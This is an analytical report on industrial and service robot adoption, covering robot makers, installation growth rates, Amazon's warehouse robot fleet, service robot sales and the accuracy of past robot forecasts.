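Fanuc has made more industrial robots than any other company. It was making about 8,000 a month when it completed its 750,000th in mid-2021, according to the IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot*. A year at that pace would have supplied about 18% of the robots that factories installed worldwide in 2021.

ABB's robot business is the second largest, with more than 430,000 robots installed, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing of its sale. The business has about 7,000 employees and had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024. ABB planned to list it as a separate company, but in October 2025 agreed to sell it to the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $5.375 billion. The sale was subject to approval by regulators in the European Union, China and the United States, according to SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics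 Business* (2025).

In November 2026 China prohibited SoftBank from buying the Chinese part of ABB's robotics business. ABB and SoftBank were considering separating that part so the rest of the sale could go ahead, according to EconoTimes' *ABB and SoftBank Weigh China Carve-Out After Robotics Deal Ban* (2026). A split would be difficult because China is the business's largest national market and has one of its three manufacturing hubs, along with Sweden and the United States.

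The other two long-established leaders are Yaskawa, which shipped its 500,000th robot in early 2021, and the German company KUKA. The Chinese appliance maker Midea had bought about 95% of KUKA's shares by January 2017 and later bought the rest.

Estun, Inovance and Efort are among the leading Chinese makers. Estun and Inovance made motor drives and controls before they made robots, so they already had some of the necessary technology. Chinese makers installed 195,000 robots in their home market in 2025, about one and a half times what Fanuc could produce in a year at full capacity. However, many companies share those sales, and none has made robots for as long as Fanuc.

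### Why most American makers left

American companies made the first industrial robots, but in 1991 the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* described the country as "nearly out of the industrial robot business". The value of robots shipped by American plants fell by a third, from $225.5 million in 1984 to less than $150.6 million in 1989. Imports doubled over the same period, from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Imports made up at least 62.7% of the American market in 1989, or about 75% including imported robots that companies in the United States shipped on to customers.

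General Motors and other car makers cut their robot orders after 1985, but the market recovered. In 1990, American manufacturers ordered a record $517.4 million worth of robots, a third more than in 1985, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*. Orders in the third quarter of 1990 were almost twice as high as a year earlier, at 1,236 robots. Imports filled more than 80% of those orders, even though the dollar had weakened since 1985, which should have helped American plants compete.

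American makers' main problem was that they sold too few robots to cover their high costs. In 1989 they used only 54% of their production capacity. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and its investment fell from $22 million in 1986 to $6.5 million in 1989. Japanese makers could spread development costs over a much larger home market. The president of GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and Fanuc, told the Associated Press that Japanese makers sold almost as many robots in a year as American factories had installed in total.

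American makers also misjudged what customers wanted. Many of their early robots were too complicated, and one company kept developing hydraulic robots after the market had moved to electric ones. The Commerce Department adds that Japanese and European makers received substantial government support. However, it began its study after hearing from people in the American industry, who had reason to emphasise foreign subsidies.

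Large companies such as Westinghouse left the robot business. Cincinnati Milacron, the largest American robot manufacturer, announced in February 1991 that it would sell its robot business to ABB. GMFanuc remained the largest seller in the country, but it imported most of its machines from Japan.

### Record rates of growth

The table shows the largest one-year increases in world installations since 2003, followed by two longer periods. The figures up to 2015 come from the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016), and those for 2016 to 2021 from the IFR's *World Robotics 2022* (2022).

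| Period | Installed in the first year | Installed in the last year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2010 | 60,000 | 121,000 | about 100% |
| 2010 to 2011 | 121,000 | 166,000 | 37% |
| 2016 to 2017 | 304,000 | 400,000 | 32% |
| 2020 to 2021 | 394,000 | 517,000 | 31% |
| 2012 to 2018 | 159,000 | 423,000 | 18% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 423,000 | 600,000 | 5% |

The doubling of sales in 2010 is weak evidence of how fast makers can expand, because it only returned sales to their level before the financial crisis. The increases in 2011 and 2017 are better evidence, since both started from a record level. Installations in 2021 were 31% higher than in 2020 but only 22% above the previous record.

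The longest unbroken run of growth lasted six years, from 2012 to 2018, at a pace that doubles output about every four years and three months. Japan's growth was faster from 1980 to 1985, when the number of robots it added each year rose by 39% a year. But the total rise in that annual number, about 21,000 robots, was smaller than the world's increase in 2025 alone.

Revisions can change a single year's growth rate by a few percentage points. In *Global industrial robot sales doubled over the past five years*, the IFR first reported 381,000 installations for 2017, an increase of 30%. It later raised the number to 400,000.

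### Whether demand or capacity was the limit

Fanuc's expansion gives the clearest comparison of capacity with output. In April 2017, in the middle of the boom, Fanuc announced a factory that would raise its capacity from 6,000 to 11,000 robots a month. The factory was due to open in August 2018, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (2017). World robot installations fell in 2019.

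Fanuc made its 500,000th robot in late 2017. Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *FANUC produces 750,000th industrial robot* (2021) dates the 750,000th to mid-2021. Fanuc thus made 250,000 robots in about 43 months, or 5,800 a month, slightly less than it could have made without the new factory. The extra capacity was useful in peak months, however. By mid-2021 Fanuc was making about 8,000 robots a month, a third more than its old capacity and 73% of its new capacity. A shortage of electronic components in 2021, rather than a lack of orders, may explain some of the unused capacity.

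Robot makers have sometimes raised output despite warnings of shortages. In 2011 the IFR's president said that a lack of components and capacity might affect some of the 140,000 installations the IFR expected that year, according to Drives & Controls' *Industrial robot sales head for a record in 2011* (2011). Factories installed 166,000 robots that year, though some customers may have had to wait.

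Supply held installations back more clearly after the pandemic. The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots* (2023) reports that scarce inputs still delayed projects in 2022, though less than in 2021. Europe installed a record 92,393 robots in 2023, partly by finishing these delayed projects. In the United States, orders fell in the first half of 2023, but production stayed high because makers were working through old orders, according to Robotics 24/7's *World Robotics Report 2023 Shows Ongoing Global Growth in Installations, Finds IFR* (2023). Once makers had caught up, world installations stayed at about 540,000 in both 2023 and 2024. If capacity had been the main limit, installations should have kept rising as parts became available.

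### Booms and slumps

Robots are investment goods, so a small change in a customer's production can cause a large change in its orders, which economists call the accelerator effect. Suppose a car maker has 1,200 robots and replaces 100 of them each year. If its production stays the same, it orders 100 robots. If production grows by 5%, it needs another 60 and orders 160. If production falls by 5%, it can leave 60 old robots unreplaced and order only 40. A swing from 5% growth to a 5% decline therefore cuts its orders by 75%.

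The actual swings have also been large. World installations fell by 47% in 2009 because many companies postponed investments during the financial crisis (IFR, 2019). Japan's installations fell from a peak of 44,000 in 2005 to 12,767 in 2009. Electronics makers increased their robot purchases by 24% a year from 2013 and took 31% of all new robots in 2017, but world demand for electronic devices fell substantially in 2018, according to the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019).

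A robot maker that builds enough capacity for its best year has to pay for idle machines and staff in the others. If it expects a boom to last only two years, and a new factory takes more than one to build, it may do better to let customers wait. Makers were rarely confident enough to build as fast as they could, so past output is a poor guide to the fastest growth physically possible. Large advance orders or government guarantees could make faster expansion worth the risk.

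### From 600,000 to 6 million robots a year

If parts suppliers and robot makers could double their capacity every two years, output would rise from 600,000 robots a year in 2025 to 6 million a year in 2032. This tenfold increase takes log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings, or 6.6 years. The table compares this with slower rates.

| Growth in output | Per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 41% | 6.6 years |
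| Every year like 2017 | 32% | 8.4 years |
| As from 2012 to 2018 | 18% | 14 years |
| As the IFR forecasts for 2025 to 2029 | 8% | 31 years |
| As from 2018 to 2025 | 5% | 46 years |

Under the fastest assumption, factories would install about 14 million robots between 2026 and 2031. If each robot stays in service for 12 years, as the IFR assumes, the stock would reach roughly 17.5 million by the end of 2031, more than three times its 2025 level.

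A single company could plausibly double its output in two years. Fanuc planned to add 83% to its capacity within 16 months of announcing the new factory. But a tenfold increase would require the whole industry to double its output more than three times in a row, and it could grow only as fast as its slowest supplier. If gear makers could double their capacity only every three years, the tenfold increase would take 10 years. Making six million six-axis arms a year would require 36 million joint gears, and a humanoid robot usually has several times as many joints as an arm.

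The calculation also assumes that somebody buys the robots. At the 2024 average price of about $31,000, 6 million arms would cost $186 billion a year. Complete systems cost about three times as much as the arms alone, so buyers would spend around $560 billion a year, compared with $56 billion for 600,000 robots. Mass production would probably lower the price of the arms, but about two-thirds of the spending is on the rest of the system.

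The most important omission is integration. Suppose each robot takes 300 hours of engineering and installation work, an invented figure. Installing 600,000 robots a year then takes 100,000 full-time workers, and installing 6 million takes a million. If the number of trained workers grew by 10% a year, it would nearly double in 6.6 years. Integrators could then install 6 million robots a year only if the work per robot fell from 300 hours to about 56. Standard cells that customers order in large numbers might get close to that. Neuromeka's cable station took far longer, with over a year of development and integration at one factory.

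## Warehouse fleets and service robots

The number of robots in Amazon's warehouses grew from about 15,000 at the end of 2014 to a million in June 2025, or 49% a year. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by about 12% a year over roughly the same period. Almost all of Amazon's robots carry goods and cannot grasp anything, so they aren't included in the industrial total. Most need surroundings as carefully prepared as a welding robot's, but Amazon can prepare a whole building at once for millions of different products.

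### How the Kiva system works

Most of the fleet descends from a system developed by Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014). In a conventional warehouse, workers walk to the shelves. Bailey's *Amazon's new robot army ready to ship* (2014) reports that workers at Amazon's centre in Tracy, California, walked miles of aisles until the company refitted the building with robots in summer 2014.

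The Kiva system brings the shelves to the workers. The shelves are movable four-sided towers that stand close together on a flat floor marked with a grid of barcodes. When a customer orders a bottle of shampoo, central software selects a free robot, a workstation and a tower that holds the shampoo, and plans a route. The robot reads the barcodes as it drives over them to track its exact position. It slides under the tower, lifts it and carries it to the workstation. A worker takes out the shampoo, and the robot takes the tower away.

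The robots run inside a fenced area, according to DP Tribune's *Amazon debuts a pair of new warehouse robots*. Amazon says a worker who has to go in, perhaps to pick up a fallen item, wears a vest that makes nearby robots stop. Because nobody normally walks between the towers, the building needs no wide aisles. The Tracy warehouse could therefore hold 50% more stock, and it could have an order ready in 13 minutes.

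This arrangement makes the robot's job very simple, because it doesn't have to recognise the shampoo or predict what a person will do next. The worker still does the difficult part, taking the item off a crowded shelf, which even Amazon's newer Vulcan arm often failed to do.

Preparing the surroundings also costs less per product in a warehouse than in a factory, where a new product often needs new fixtures. A shelf compartment can hold almost any product that fits, so Amazon can add a new shampoo without changing the floor, the towers or the robots.

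### Why Amazon could expand so quickly

Amazon controls the buildings, the software and the robots, so it can deploy thousands of robots with a single decision. Its Tracy warehouse had 3,000 robots a few months after its refit, about a fifth of Amazon's fleet at the time. By June 2025, according to Amazon, the company had a million robots at more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,300 per site. Factories usually install robots one at a time or in small groups.

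The number of Amazon sites with robots rose 30-fold between the end of 2014 and June 2025, while the number of robots per site only a little more than doubled, so most of the growth came from repeating a similar installation at more sites. Amazon also designed new buildings around the robots. The Tracy site used Amazon's eighth generation of warehouse technology, and the first twelfth-generation centre opened in Louisiana in 2024 with eight robot systems, according to Fortune (2024).

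Amazon could introduce new hardware more easily because it controlled both the buildings and the robots. In 2014 it began developing a replacement for Kiva's original carrier while new European warehouses were already under construction, Huxiu reports. The new robot, Hercules, could lift 567 kg. It had half as many parts and was about 20 cm tall instead of 30, which left more room for stock. In 2017 Amazon put it into six European sites within three months. An outside supplier would probably have had to negotiate a contract for each site, or at least for each customer.

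Software improvements can also reach the whole fleet. In 2025 Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates robot traffic, and expected it to cut travel time by 10%. If the robots did nothing but travel, that would be like adding 111,000 robots to a fleet of a million. The real gain is smaller because robots also spend time lifting towers and waiting at workstations.

The system was expensive, but Amazon's director of investor relations told investors in 2015 that higher storage density and throughput offset the capital cost, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon now has 30,000 robots shipping you packages from its warehouses* (2015). A company renting half a warehouse for three years would have much less time to benefit from the extra storage space and might have to remove the system when the lease ended.

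### Amazon's fleet from 2012 to 2026

Even with these advantages, Amazon was slow to start. It deployed 1,382 Kiva robots in three centres in the third quarter of 2013 (Amazon, 2013). In May 2014, more than two years after it bought Kiva, it had only about 1,300, but the number rose more than tenfold by the end of that year.

The table uses Amazon's own figures. Digital Commerce 360 reported those for 2014 and 2015, GeekWire those for 2016, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Has Used Over 200,000 Robotic Drives Around The World* those for 2019. The later figures come directly from Amazon, including Amazon (2021) for May 2021 and, for 2022, the company's review of its first ten years with robots.

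| Date | Robots | Sites with robots | Robots per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 1,300 | – | – |
| End of 2014 | 15,000 | 10 | 1,500 |
| September 2015 | 30,000 | 13 | 2,300 |
| 2016 | 45,000 | 20 | 2,300 |
| Early 2019 (United States) | 100,000 | 25 | 4,000 |
| June 2019 | 200,000 | – | – |
| May 2021 | 350,000 | – | – |
| 2022 | 520,000 | – | – |
| Between 2022 and 2025 | 750,000 | – | – |
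| June 2025 | 1 million | 300 | 3,300 |

The apparent doubling in early 2019 comes at least partly from a change in what Amazon counted. The first figure covered only American centres, while the second covered the whole world and included systems from other makers. By 2025 Amazon was also counting robots of all kinds instead of just "drive units", but this added little to the total because it had only a few thousand arms.

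Growth of Amazon's robot fleet has slowed as the fleet has become larger. It averaged 78% a year from the end of 2014 to June 2019 and 31% from then to June 2025, including about 24% a year from June 2022. Growth since June 2025 is unclear. Amazon's shareholder letter of April 2026 gave the number of robots as "over one million" (Amazon), and a vice president gave the same figure that October. At 24% a year, the fleet would have reached about 1.3 million by October. Amazon might well have announced that, so growth has probably slowed further.

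Amazon was also becoming a much larger company. It had about 10 robots for every 100 employees at the end of 2014 and about 64 in mid-2025. This ratio grew by about 20% a year, compared with 49% for the number of robots. The 20% figure is probably the fairer one to compare with growth in manufacturing robot density, and it is close to the growth rate of China's robot stock between 2020 and 2025. The comparison is rough because Amazon's employees include office staff and its robots do much simpler work than industrial arms.

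### Robots and warehouse staff

For most of this period Amazon added people and robots at the same time. Its workforce grew from 154,000 at the end of 2014 to 306,000 in 2016 and peaked at about 1.6 million in 2021, according to AMALYTIX, a software vendor. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of robots nearly tripled while the number of employees barely changed. Amazon had 1.56 million employees at the end of 2024 (Digital Commerce 360 (2025)) and 1,576,000 a year later, according to its annual report.

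The number of warehouse staff is harder to track. Amazon had about 1.2 million warehouse staff in 2025, according to GeekWire's *Amazon's robot workforce hits 1 million*. The oldest similar figure is from October 2012, when Amazon (2012) reported more than 20,000 people in 40 American fulfilment centres. That figure excludes other countries and the 50,000 seasonal workers the company was about to hire, so comparing it with the 2025 total would greatly exaggerate the growth.

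Amazon's headcount levelled off after 2021, but this doesn't prove that robots replaced workers. The company had hired heavily during the pandemic and might have stopped anyway. The totals also leave out contractors and temporary workers. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found the average Amazon facility had 670 employees in 2024, the fewest in 16 years. Robots could explain the decline, but so could the opening of many small delivery depots.

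Amazon's sorting centre in Denver shows why total employment can be misleading. An employee there says in Amazon's *New robots, new jobs* that the centre has as many people as before it got its 800 or so robots, and that the robots handle the extra packages. If this is right, nobody lost a job, but Amazon would probably have had to hire more people without the robots. The company still needs a great deal of labor at peak times, and in October 2026 it announced its largest ever Christmas hiring (Hale 2026, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*).

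### Other warehouses after Kiva left the market

After the purchase, Amazon stopped supplying Kiva's system to other companies, so they had to find or build alternatives. Quiet Logistics, which had used Kiva robots to pack orders for online shops, developed its own robot and spun the project off as Locus Robotics. Former Kiva employees founded another supplier, 6 River Systems. Both suppliers' robots drive among workers in ordinary aisles, so each robot needs more sensors but the building needs fewer changes. This design suits a company that rents its warehouse or wants to start with ten robots.

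Amazon was late to adopt robots that can move freely among people. In 2019 its head of robotics expected newer models to leave the fenced areas, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon says its new Pegasus fulfillment center robot improves throughput by 50%*. In 2021 experts at three robotics companies judged Amazon's test robots to be at least two years behind commercial ones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What’s Going On With Amazon’s “High-Tech” Warehouse Robots?*. The experts may have been competitors, and they were judging videos of prototypes. But Amazon introduced Proteus, its first fully autonomous mobile robot, only in 2022, when it already had the world's largest fleet, with 520,000 drive units.

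Sales by other suppliers have also grown. The International Federation of Robotics knew of 333 companies that made logistics robots in 2025, according to its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). They sold 102,900 of these robots in 2024, 14% more than the year before, and 117,500 in 2025, up 21%.

These figures almost certainly leave out most of Amazon's robots, probably because Amazon makes them for its own use and doesn't sell them. The company makes its robots in the United States and added an average of 160,000 a year between 2022 and 2025, but the International Federation of Robotics counted only 8,927 professional service robots of all kinds for the Americas in 2023. Amazon alone seems to have added more mobile robots a year than all the suppliers in the survey sold for logistics.

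### What the sales figures for service robots measure

Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Logistics robots made up 47% of them. Households bought 34.2 million consumer robots, up 37%.

These figures are sales in a single year, so the 250,000 should be compared with the 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, not the 5 million in operation. Estimating the number of service robots in use would require knowing how long they last. With steady sales of 117,500 logistics robots a year, the number in use would level off at about 590,000 if each lasted five years and 1.2 million if each lasted ten.

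The survey also covers only part of the industry. The 2026 edition is based on 238 suppliers, though the IFR knew of 944 a year earlier, and the IFR doesn't scale the results up to the whole market. The suppliers that respond vary from year to year, so the IFR strongly discourages comparing editions. The table shows the size of the problem, and its last column divides the 2025 sales by the reported growth.

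| Type of robot | 2024 sales, 2025 edition | 2025 sales, 2026 edition | Reported growth | 2024 sales implied by the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 199,000 | 250,000 | 24% | 202,000 |
| Logistics | 102,900 | 117,500 | 21% | 97,000 |
| Consumer | 20.1 million | 34.2 million | 37% | 25 million |

The reported growth rates are more reliable than a direct comparison of the two editions, which would show consumer sales growing by 70%, because each survey asks companies for sales in two consecutive years (International Federation of Robotics, *Sources Methods WR 2025 Service Robots*, 2025). The reported rates may still be too high, since the surveys miss companies that have gone out of business.

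Suppliers had more than 24,500 professional robots on rental ("robot-as-a-service") contracts in 2024, 31% more than the year before. Rental is now the most common way to pay for logistics robots in the United States.

### Vacuum cleaners, milking robots and surgical robots

Service robots vary even more than factory robots do in how much preparation they need and how serious their mistakes are. The table compares five groups. The figures for household robots are based on their 97% share of consumer robot sales in 2024.

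| Type of robot | Yearly sales | Preparation of the surroundings | Cost of an error | Who pays for installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robots, such as vacuum cleaners | 19.5 million (2024) | The owner picks up cables and toys | A dirty patch of floor | The owner, with a few minutes' work |
| Hospitality robots | 42,000 (2024, down 11%) | Staff map the rooms | A delay or an annoyed guest | The business or a rental company |
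| Farm robots, including milking robots | 19,500 (2024, down 6%) | For milking, a special stall and often a new barn layout | Lost milk or a sick cow | The farmer |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 (2025, up 57%) | A sterile room and a trained team | Injury or death | The hospital |
| Robots for care at home | 536 (2024) | Little, because people live there | Injury to a frail person | The household or whoever funds its care |

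Robot vacuum cleaners don't face most of the problems that slowed factory robots. A home is untidy, but the floor is flat and the robot doesn't have to grasp anything. If it gets stuck under a sofa, the owner pulls it out. The buyer doesn't need an integrator, and the maker can develop one product and sell it to millions of people.

Even so, household robots have not spread especially quickly relative to the number of possible buyers. Robot vacuums have been on sale since the early 2000s. If households bought 33 million robots a year and each lasted five years, about 165 million would be in use, or roughly one for every 12 of the world's more than 2 billion households. The survey misses some makers, so the true number of robots is probably higher, but some homes have more than one.

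Milking robots need far more preparation. The farmer may have to rebuild part of the barn, train the herd and sell cows whose udders don't suit the machine. A cow walks into a stall to get feed, a reader identifies her by a tag, and a sensor finds her teats so that the arm can attach the milking cups. One machine usually serves around 60 cows, and a long breakdown is serious because they need milking every day. Farm robot sales fell in 2024, mainly because of weaker sales of cultivation and milking robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Farm incomes and interest rates may explain one bad year just as well as the technology does.

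Sales of surgical robots rose by 41% in 2024, according to van der Hoeven, in *IFR*, and by 57% in 2025, even though errors in surgery can kill. A surgeon controls the instruments of most of these machines throughout the operation, so the robot adds precision and steadiness without having to decide what to do. The operating theatre is already a carefully prepared room with trained staff, and a hospital can spread the high price of the machine over many expensive operations. This growth is therefore weak evidence that robots will soon be able to work alone where mistakes are dangerous.

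A robot won't necessarily sell well just because its mistakes do little harm and it is easy to install. Most hospitality robots guide visitors, give information or let people attend from a distance, and they need few changes to the building, yet their sales fell in 2024. A hotel gains little from a robot that directs guests to the lift if the hotel still needs someone at the front desk. Warehouse robots had a clearer benefit because they eliminated hours of walking from every shift.

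### Do robots spread faster outside factories?

Recent growth rates partly support the idea that robots spread quickly outside factories. Professional service robot sales rose by 9% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, while industrial robot installations were flat in 2024 and rose by 11% in 2025. But service robots started from a lower level. The suppliers in the IFR's latest service robot survey, its 25th since around 2000, sold fewer than half as many professional robots as factories installed industrial ones.

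Many of the professional robots also work in places much like factories. The most important group of logistics robots moves goods indoors, away from public traffic, according to *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Excluding logistics robots, about 132,000 professional robots were sold in 2025. The IFR's growth rates imply that these sales grew by about 4% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, which is too uneven to establish a trend.

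Household robots and Amazon's warehouse fleet both spread fast, but for different reasons. Amazon could repeat an expensive installation at hundreds of its own sites, while robot vacuum cleaners needed almost no installation. Milking robots have neither advantage, because each farmer has to adapt a different barn and bear the cost of failures. Home-care robots have to handle the most variation with the least room for error, and suppliers reported selling only 536 of them in 2024.

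Construction is a similar test because every building site is different and changes daily. Suppliers sold 16% more construction and demolition robots in 2024, but the IFR still called construction a niche market. idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026) reports that construction robots were increasingly moving from pilot projects into practical use in 2026. A contractor may have to repeat the preparation at every site, whereas Amazon can use the same floor markings for years.

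## Past forecasts of robot adoption and their results

In the early 1980s, forecasters expected American factories to have between 50,000 and 150,000 robots by 1990. The actual number was about 37,000. Forecasts have also been much too low. In 2013, the International Federation of Robotics forecast less than two thirds of the number of robots that factories actually installed in 2016.

### Forecasts for 1990

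Hunt and Hunt, two economists at the Upjohn Institute, a labor research centre in Michigan, made one of the more careful forecasts in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983). They estimated each use of robots, such as painting or machine loading, separately. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots in the United States by 1990, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982.

They also collected forecasts from people in and around the industry. The table compares these with the American trade body's 1991 figure of 37,000 robots, as reported by the Associated Press.

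| Forecaster | Robots in the US in 1990 | Forecast divided by actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America (the trade body) | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| University of Michigan survey of experts | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |

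The number of American robots grew by about 23% a year from 1982 to 1990, while Hunt and Hunt's forecast range required 28 to 39%. Small differences in the growth rate greatly change the total over eight years. Hunt and Hunt calculated that 6,800 robots would become 55,470 at 30% annual growth and 100,354 at 40%.

The country eventually reached the forecast numbers. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reports the trade body's estimate as 53,000 robots, so the lowest forecast came true about four years late. The highest forecast took until 2005, when Assembly's *Robotics industry had a record 2005* put the estimate at 158,000.

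Popular writers were much further off. Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid to late 1980s, though his figure included jobs lost to foreign production. Hunt and Hunt expected robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990, or two jobs per robot. At that rate, displacing 10 million workers would have taken 5 million robots, about as many as the world had in 2025.

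Cetron and O'Toole predicted up to 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, which would have been 40 for every robot. Robot makers complained to Hunt and Hunt about such predictions.

Ayres and Miller thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all machine operators in American manufacturing by 2025. Hunt and Hunt objected that this described what robots might be able to do, not what companies were likely to buy. In 2025 the United States had 323 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, and its factories still employed millions of production workers.

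### General Motors and the slump after 1985

GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990, more than a third of the number the United States actually had that year. The plan relied on assembly robots, which hardly existed yet. GM had 17 of them in 1980 and wanted 5,000 by 1990, with most to be added after 1985.

Roger Smith, who became GM's chief executive in 1981, hoped automation would cut labor costs and let the company catch up with Japanese car makers. GM spent about $45 billion on its car business between 1980 and 1986, according to the Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. Robots can account for only a small part of this. A study for the US Department of Transportation, quoted by Hunt and Hunt, put the cost of a complete welding system with 12 robots at $2.5 million, or about $208,000 per robot. At that price, all 14,000 robots would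 have cost about $2.9 billion.

Faults in the computer systems of the new factories kept some plants at 50% of capacity, and internal reports found in 1985 that the Japanese cost advantage had not changed after four years of heavy spending. According to the case study, the factories worked badly because GM automated before it had improved how it organised production. Toyota used less automation than Nissan but was more successful. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several car makers, said that highly automated plants replaced assembly workers with more expensive technicians and had to run at full speed to repay their cost.

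GM made up 40% of the American robot market, so its decisions affected the whole industry. Its joint venture GMFanuc lost $90 million in orders from car makers, who blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash. GMFanuc's sales fell to $103 million in 1987 but recovered to a record $223 million by 1990.

Sources give different dates for the start of the slump. The table compares figures from the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987) with two reports by the technology news service Tech Monitor, one of which quotes GMFanuc's president.

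| Source of the figures | 1985 | 1986 | Change in units | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade body, shipments (Chicago Fed) | 6,209 ($443 million) | 6,219 ($441 million) | 0% | 0% |
| Census Bureau, shipments (Chicago Fed) | 5,466 ($276 million) | 6,150 ($251 million) | +13% | −9% |
| Trade body, sales (Tech Monitor) | 6,748 ($483 million) | 5,713 ($364 million) | −15% | −25% |
| GMFanuc's president, sales (Tech Monitor) | $600 million | $600 million | – | 0% |

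The trade body's two sets of figures may differ because one counts deliveries and the other counts new orders, which fall first when customers cancel. None of the four shows any growth in value in 1986, after sales more than doubled between 1983 and 1985. GMFanuc's president expected a further drop of 30% in 1987 and almost no growth in the following two years.

Time magazine reported that the industry had once hoped for as much as $4 billion in sales by 1990. Orders that year came to $517 million, about an eighth of that amount.

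### What extending the trend would have given

Japan had 93,000 robots in 1985, and robot density in the leading countries had been growing by about 47% a year. Ten more years of growth at that rate would have given Japan about 4.4 million robots in 1995 (93,000 × 1.47¹⁰). The whole world had 610,000 robots in 1993.

The forecast also implied impossible sales. Japan would have had to add 1.4 million robots in 1995, more than twice as many as the world installed in 2025. By 1998 it would have had more robots than it had factory workers in 1985.

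A worldwide forecast would also have been too high. The US International Trade Commission put the number of robots outside Communist countries at about 50,000 in 1982. If that number had grown by 44% a year, the average rate in Tani's eight countries, it would have reached 2.8 million in 1993, about 4.5 times the actual stock.

Tani's data covered about a decade of fast growth, too long for a forecaster in 1985 to dismiss as one or two lucky years. But even Japan had fewer than one robot per hundred factory workers during that period, so the growth rate was weak evidence of how many robots manufacturers would eventually want.

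### The IFR's forecasts since 2012

The IFR's yearly report forecasts installations for the current year and the next three. The table shows the final year of the forecast from each of nine editions.

| Edition | Forecast year | Forecast installations | Actual installations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2015 | 200,000 | 254,000 | −21% |
| 2013 | 2016 | 192,000 | 304,000 | −37% |
| 2014 | 2017 | 288,000 | 400,000 | −28% |
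| 2015 | 2018 | 400,000 | 423,000 | −5% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | 381,000 | +9% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 521,000 | 394,000 | +32% |
| 2018 | 2021 | 600,000 | 526,000 | +14% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 698,000 | 600,000 | +16% |

News reports give the forecasts from 2012 (*Industrial robots survive economic slowdown*), 2014 (*Industrial robots sales to increase*) and 2015 (Tobe, *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018*). The others come from IFR publications, including *World Robotics 2013* (2013), *How robots conquer industry worldwide* (2017) and *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018).

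Some forecasts in the table are approximate. The 2012 edition predicted "more than" 200,000 and the 2018 edition "over" 600,000. The 2014 edition gave a growth rate of 12% a year instead of a total. The 2022 forecast, in IFR's *All time high with half a million robots installed*, was growth in the "medium to upper single-digit range", entered in the table as 7%. The outcomes include later revisions to the IFR's first figures, such as 384,000 installations for 2020, according to Industrial Automation India's *Robot Sales Rise Again* (2021), and 517,000 for 2021.

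The forecasts missed by 19% on average. All four made from 2012 to 2015 were too low and all five made later were too high, so the average signed error is only about −2%.

The IFR seems to have based its forecasts heavily on recent growth. In 2013, after sales had fallen by 4%, it expected growth of 6% a year from 2014 to 2016, just before a boom. In 2017, after several years of rapid growth, it expected 15% a year, but the boom ended in 2018. Its forecasts were still more accurate than assuming sales would stay at the latest yearly total available at the time, which would have produced an average error of 34%.

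Forecasts for the current year were more accurate, but in nine editions between 2012 and 2025 they still missed by about 7% on average, even though the IFR usually publishes them in September. *World Robotics 2024* (Müller, 2024) had the most accurate one, forecasting 541,000 installations in 2024, when factories installed 542,076.

The number of robots in use is easier to predict than yearly sales, because most of the robots that will be in use three years later are already installed. The 2013 edition's forecast of the number in use was 9% too low, and the 2016 edition's was about 4% too low. The 2017 edition predicted that 3.05 million robots would be in use at the end of 2020, and the actual number was about 3 million, although its forecast of 2020 sales was 32% too high.

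### China and Foxconn

The largest underestimates were for China. In 2013 the IFR expected Chinese factories to install 38,000 robots in 2016, but they installed 96,500. Part of the error arose because the Chinese figures behind the forecast left out robots from Chinese makers. Those makers had a little under 30% of the market in 2016, so foreign makers sold about 69,000 robots there, still far more than the forecast.

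A year later the IFR raised its forecast for Chinese installations in 2017 to about 100,000, but the actual number was 156,000. Its 2017 edition was then too optimistic about 2020. It forecast 210,000 installations in China, where the actual number was 168,000, and 50,000 in South Korea, where it was about 31,000. China accounted for about half of the world error in the forecast for 2016, but only a third of the error in the forecast for 2020.

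In 2011 Terry Gou, chairman of the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which assembles phones in China, said the company would go from about 10,000 robots to a million within three years. Foxconn would have needed nearly twice as many industrial robots as the whole world installed from 2012 to 2014, which was about 558,000.

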